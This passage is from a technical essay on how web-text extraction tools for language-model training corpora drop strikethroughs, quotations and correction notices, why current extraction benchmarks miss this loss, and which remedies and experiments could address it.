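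Finally, builders train small models on each tool's output and compare their benchmark scores. FineWeb compared trafilatura with WET files this way. *Blu-WERP* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company BluBridge, repeated the test with more tools. The average score was 40.57% for WET files, 44.02% for Resiliparse, 44.29% for trafilatura and 44.74% for jusText. Replacing WET files clearly helped, but the choice of replacement hardly mattered. Li and colleagues also found no consistent winner on general benchmarks. When they repeated training runs at a small scale, Resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, and scores varied between runs by more than that difference.

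The methods can give different results. Li and colleagues point out that trafilatura did much better than jusText in the comparison with human selections, but models that Nvidia trained on the two extractors' output performed similarly.

Similar averages can also hide large differences. When Li and colleagues filtered the output of all three tools in the same way, 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one of the tools. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on data in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables, and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9, against 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model trained without the extra table pages scored 1.1. Li and colleagues can't rule out that other differences between the extractions contributed.

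The damage to tables became visible only when someone asked questions that depended on tables. A general benchmark has few questions, if any, that depend on whether an author crossed something out, so it would not reveal the same kind of damage to strikethrough.

The 61% figure also means that comparing a model trained on one tool's output with a model trained on another's would not isolate the effect of lost marks. The two models would have been trained on largely different pages, which could explain any difference between them.

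### What the scores count

*WCXB* (Foley, 2026) collected 2,008 recent pages, including forums, shops and documentation as well as articles, and compared 13 extractors on 1,497 of them. The scoring program lowercases the text, splits it at every character that isn't a letter or digit, and counts the words that the output shares with the reference. The splitting removes tildes and quotation marks before the counting starts. Foley deliberately left formatting out of the reference text so that the score would measure only whether the content was complete.

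For the sentence about the reopening, the score depends on whether the reference includes the struck-out day:

| Output | Reference has "Friday" | Reference omits "Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge will reopen on ~~Friday~~ Saturday. | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The bridge will reopen on Friday Saturday. | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The bridge will reopen on Saturday. | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Whether or not the reference text includes the withdrawn word "Friday", a version that keeps the word with its editorial mark gets the same score as one that keeps the word without the mark. If the reference does include "Friday", a tool that deletes the word scores lower than one that presents it as current.

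Trafilatura's developers use a different test, which checks whether chosen passages appear in the output. It has 2,236 passages that should appear and 2,250 that shouldn't, from 750 documents. Many of the unwanted passages come from side columns, headers and footers. Publishers also put corrections there, so a developer who tunes a tool on this test has a reason to discard corrections too.

*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the strictest of these tests, WebMainBench, which is built from 7,809 pages. Annotators selected the HTML elements that hold the main content, and html2text then converted the selection to Markdown. Because html2text can mark deletions with tildes and block quotations with angle brackets, the reference text may contain both. The score is an $F_1$ based on runs of five consecutive tokens.

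This score could register a lost strikethrough, but only just. Take a page of 2,345 tokens, the benchmark's average, with one struck-out word, and count each pair of tildes as one token. The reference has 2,341 five-token runs, of which seven include a tilde pair. Without the tildes, the output has 2,339 runs, of which 2,334 match the reference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2334}{2339 + 2341} \approx 0.997.$$

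Dropping the strikethrough lowers the score by less than 0.003. Nobody would notice a change that small on this benchmark, where Trafilatura scores 0.64 and Dripper 0.88. If the annotators had left the Mill Lane correction box out of the reference, keeping it would lower the score by about 0.005, so the tool would be penalized more for keeping the correction than for dropping the strikethrough.

The software page for WebMainBench lists separate scores for text, code, formulas and tables, but none for struck-out text or quotations.

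| Test | Reference | Scores for particular elements |
|---|---|---|
| Bevendorff and colleagues | Plain running text | None |
| Trafilatura's own test | Chosen passages | None |
| WCXB | Plain text | None |
| WebMainBench | Markdown | Code, formulas, tables |

Dropping formatting can even raise the separate score for text. On a subset of 545 pages, trafilatura's plain-text output scores 0.71 for text and its Markdown output scores 0.69. A developer who cared only about prose would choose plain text, though that setting scores zero for code and tables.

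WebMainBench lets users add their own scores, and its reference data includes the selected HTML, which should still contain any `del` tags. A developer could therefore calculate

$$\text{mark recall} = \frac{\text{struck-out passages that the output marks or omits}}{\text{all struck-out passages in the main content}}.$$

A tool could score perfectly by returning nothing, so the developer would have to report this score alongside the text score. A similar score for quotations would count the passages whose start and end a reader can still find in the extracted text. Each score would need little new annotation and would show a loss that current scores don't measure.

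### Extractors that use a language model

Better software may not solve the problem by itself. Ma and colleagues present their extractor, MinerU-HTML, as a way to preserve document structure, and Dripper is a closely related version of the same software. Both work in stages:

1. A program removes elements that rarely hold main content and splits the page into blocks.
2. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads a shortened copy of the blocks and labels each one "main" or "other".
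3. The program takes the "main" blocks from a fuller copy of the page.
4. A converter turns them into Markdown.

The model selects blocks without rewriting them, so it can't invent text. A `del` tag inside a paragraph could survive the first three stages but might be lost in the last, where Ma and colleagues' converter sorts content into titles, paragraphs, formulas, code, tables, lists, images, video and audio. The converter has no category for quotations or struck-out text, so "Friday" would presumably become an ordinary word in a paragraph, and the contractor's statement would become an ordinary paragraph.

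The first stage removes every `aside`, including the box containing the Mill Lane correction, before the model can classify it as important.

The training labels create further problems. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, to label Dripper's training examples. They instructed it to keep the text of forum posts, including quotes, but to discard usernames and timestamps. In the thread about narwhals and bacon, Dripper would therefore tend to keep the repeated remarks and lose the names of the people who made them. The prompt also listed publication times as "other", along with information about "the state of the content carrier". Liu and colleagues probably meant things like view counts, but a retraction notice also describes the state of an article. In uncertain cases, the labeling model had to choose "other".

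MinerU-HTML is much better than the older tools on the elements its developers targeted. It scores 0.91 for code blocks, where trafilatura scores 0.13. Its advantage in overall extraction is smaller in Foley's test, where it scores 0.827, Resiliparse 0.797 and trafilatura 0.791. Foley's own tool came first with 0.859, though Foley had tuned it on the same pages.

Models trained on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.74% for models trained on trafilatura's text from the same crawls. Both papers report these figures, probably from a single experiment. Better extraction seems to have helped, but the comparison doesn't show that editorial marks contributed to the gain, since MinerU-HTML wasn't designed to keep them.

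This approach takes a lot of computing time. Dripper processes 3.08 pages per second on one A100, a type of processor common in AI data centers. At that speed, one processor would need about 3,100 years for the 300 billion pages that Ma and colleagues analyzed. To avoid this, they sorted the pages into 1.2 billion groups with similar layouts and ran the model on one page from each. At Dripper's speed, that would take one processor about 12 years, or a thousand processors a few days. A program then applies the rules learned from that page to the rest of its group. If the chosen page has no correction, the rules may discard corrections on the other pages.

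*PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) writes the rules separately for each publisher. A language model reads a few sample pages and the user's requirements, then records where the publisher puts its text, dates and other details. An ordinary program uses that record on new pages without calling the model again. A builder could ask the model to save corrections in a separate field, which should work well for a large newspaper with a consistent layout but would be less practical for millions of small sites. PACE also removes style information before the model reads the sample pages, so the model still wouldn't see lines drawn by a stylesheet. Liu and Srikanth tested the extraction of article text, metadata, images and tables, but not corrections.

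### What to do with a mark once a tool has found it

Suppose an extractor can find the strikethrough. The builder still has to decide what the model should read:

```text
Markdown:  The bridge will reopen on ~~Friday~~ Saturday.
HTML:      The bridge will reopen on <del>Friday</del> Saturday.
Words:     The bridge will reopen on [crossed out: Friday] Saturday.
Deletion:  The bridge will reopen on Saturday.
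Metadata:  Updated: 2026-03-04. Changes: 1.
           The bridge will reopen on Friday Saturday.
```

The builder could also drop the page.

#### Markdown or HTML

Typed marks preserve the author's text and leave its interpretation to the model. They also add few tokens. The 2018 crawl of home pages had about 0.19 strikethrough elements per page, and pages of trafilatura output in *DataComp-LM*'s sample average 1,179 tokens. If tildes take two extra tokens per element, they would add about 0.03% to a corpus. Full HTML would add far more, because the average raw page in WebMainBench has 19 times as many tokens as its Markdown version. A builder would keep only a few tags, such as `del` and `blockquote`.

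Meta found that Markdown hurt a model trained mainly on web text, which is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues think their table results may show something similar, since Resiliparse's plain spacing worked better than trafilatura's Markdown. But models trained on Ma and colleagues' Markdown corpus did well. Adding a few tildes also changes the text much less than reformatting every heading and table.

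This remedy fails if a later cleaning step strips the tildes, as Meta's rule might. It can also fail when the tildes survive. If most struck-out text on the web is old prices, a model may learn that tildes mark a former price and learn little about what they mean around an accusation.

#### Words

A label such as "[crossed out: Friday]" uses words the model has already learned, and a filter that removes Markdown would not remove it. At about five extra tokens each, such labels would still make up less than 0.1% of a corpus. For a quotation, the extractor could put "Harrow Works said:" before each paragraph, which would also preserve the attribution when a builder splits a long document.

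Labels have to be worded neutrally. If crossed-out text were labeled "withdrawn", a finished item on a to-do list would become "[withdrawn: Download more tracks]", even though the owner had downloaded the tracks. A program that treated a pull quote as a quotation might also get the attribution wrong, crediting the newspaper's own sentence to the last person the story mentioned.

Both typed marks and written labels leave the withdrawn claim in the training text. The experiments with fiction notices suggest that a model can learn a claim largely as if the warning attached to it were absent.

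#### Deletion

Deleting the words works even if the model would never have understood the mark, and it makes the corpus slightly smaller.

But deletion can make a true page false. Suppose a teacher lists common spelling mistakes, with each wrong form crossed out and the right one next to it:

```text
Common mistakes: ~~recieve~~ receive, ~~seperate~~ separate
```

After deletion, the page reads "Common mistakes: receive, separate", which presents two correct spellings as errors. Deleting quotations would do more damage, because rebuttals would lose the claims they answer and news stories would lose most of what people told the reporter.

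#### Metadata

Some information applies to a whole document, such as its publication date, or comes from outside it, such as a separately published EU corrigendum. A corpus builder has to look up the corrigendum and attach it. A 12-token label on every document would add about 1% to a corpus, roughly thirty times what the tildes add.

A label also has to be specific. "Changes: 1" at the top of the Mill Lane page doesn't identify the sentence that changed. A model might learn to treat the whole story as less reliable, including the sentence about the fallen beam. It might also learn that updated stories are more reliable, and give more weight to the false sentence about injuries. Copying the correction itself into the text is safer.

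#### Dropping the page

The simplest remedy for a builder who has more text than needed is to drop every page that contains the markup. In the 2018 crawl, at most 1.75% of home pages had a strikethrough element, so dropping them all would remove little. Dropping pages with a `blockquote` would remove about 6%, and dropping those with an `aside`, in case it held a correction, would remove 17%.

Dropping pages that contain corrections would bias a corpus toward publishers that never admit mistakes. Suppose ten sites published the story about three injuries and only the Mill Lane newspaper corrected it. Dropping the newspaper's page would leave nine uncorrected copies and remove the only statement that nobody was hurt.

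#### Reading the words without learning to produce them

Another remedy changes the training instead of the text. Give each token a weight $w_t$ in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

If "Friday" has a weight of 0 and everything else has a weight of 1, the model still reads "Friday" before "Saturday", but training no longer rewards it for predicting "Friday" at that point. Developers often give the user's messages a weight of 0 when they fine-tune chatbots, so that the model learns to predict only the assistant's replies.

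The method adds no tokens and keeps the spelling lesson. But the pipeline must carry the position of each mark through filtering and tokenization, and ordinary text files don't record those positions. Giving every quotation a weight of 0 would also waste a lot of useful text.

A sensible default is to keep struck-out words in the stored corpus with a typed mark or neutral label. A builder can then delete the words or change their weight later without returning to the raw page to find out which ones were struck out. Correction notices should stay in the text, next to the story they correct.

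### Does a label on the document help?

Most experiments on metadata conditioning have tested labels for whole documents. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the benchmark results of one trained the ordinary way on 240 billion.

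Later studies found that the benefit depends on the label and the test prompt. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, reported that web addresses sped up training but that quality and topic labels gave no clear benefit. The addresses improved benchmark results only when the test prompts were longer. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that more detailed quality labels could also help.

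Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation based on artificial languages whose rules they controlled. Training with labels improved results when the test prompt was long enough for the model to work out what kind of text it was reading, but made them worse when the prompt gave too little context. "When does the Mill Lane footbridge reopen?" is a short prompt with few clues about the kind of page that would answer it.

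These studies mostly measured general performance. They didn't test whether a label stops a model from learning a particular false claim.

A document label also works differently from a mark on one phrase. With a label $m$ at the top, the model predicts every token from $p_\theta(x_t \mid m, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$. The label can make an encyclopedia's vocabulary or a newspaper's style more likely throughout the document, so the model gets many chances to learn what the label means. A strikethrough applies to perhaps one word in a thousand, and the model should predict the words around it as usual, so it has to learn where the mark's effect stops as well as what the mark means.

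Gao and colleagues leave out web addresses in the last 10% of training, which does no harm to the text, but leaving out the tildes at that stage would put "Friday" back as bare text just before training ends. A builder who copied this schedule for editorial marks would need to delete the struck-out words along with the tildes in the final stage.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is affordable at the scale that FineWeb's builders used to compare extractors, 1.71 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens. It would train models on four corpora that differ only in how they treat the same pages:

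| Corpus | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Bare | The words without the mark |
| Marked | The words with the mark |
| Deleted | The page without the withdrawn words |
| Absent | Ordinary pages of the same length instead |

The researchers would start from real web pages with struck-out claims and replace the names and details with invented ones, so that a model couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere. They should favor claims that are whole sentences, which don't reveal the edit once the mark is gone. For half of the claims, they would swap the withdrawn version with its replacement, to cancel out any tendency of models to find one version more likely, such as a reopening on a Saturday rather than another day.

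They would also have to choose the pages once, before making the four versions. Otherwise the filters might keep different pages in each corpus, as they did for Li and colleagues. Marks on all other pages should follow the same rule as those on the test pages, because a model that saw tildes only around the test claims would have little chance to learn what they mean.

Each withdrawn claim would appear on 1, 10 or 100 pages. For each of those pages, the corpus would contain zero, one or nine others with the correct claim. This gives nine combinations, ranging from a single page with the withdrawn claim and none with the correct claim to 100 pages with the withdrawn claim and 900 with the correct one. The copies should differ enough that deduplication doesn't remove them, as happens when many sites rewrite one story.

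To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, each combination needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 392$$

claims, or about 3,500 in total. With all the copies, that comes to roughly 570,000 pages and 670 million tokens, 2.4% of the training text. Three runs for each corpus would show how much results vary by chance, at a total of 12 training runs.

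After training, the researchers would ask about each claim in several wordings and record the probability of the withdrawn answer and of the correct one. They would measure these probabilities because a small model may rarely produce either answer after reading a page once. They would also ask questions that depend on the claim without stating it.

The researchers should also show each model some new marked pages in its prompt and ask what the author now claims. If a model trained on the marked corpus can't answer, it never learned to read the tildes, and its other results are weak evidence about a larger model that can read them.

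The comparison between corpora would then point to a remedy:

| Probability of the withdrawn answer | What a builder should do |
|---|---|
| High for bare, low for marked and deleted | Keep the marks |
| High for bare and marked, low for deleted | Delete the words or give them no weight in the loss |
| About the same for all four | Spend the effort elsewhere, at least for claims this rare |

The answer could change with repetition. Marks might be enough for a claim on one page and fail for a claim on a hundred.

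Quotations and correction boxes need their own sets of pages. Deleting a quotation often ruins the page, so it would be better to compare against a version that attributes every sentence in words. For a correction box, the useful comparison is between a notice that states the correct claim and one that only reports the error.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment with at least one larger model. In the experiments with reliable and unreliable source labels, the effect became noticeable only at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. A model with 1.71 billion parameters might ignore a strikethrough that a larger one would learn to use.
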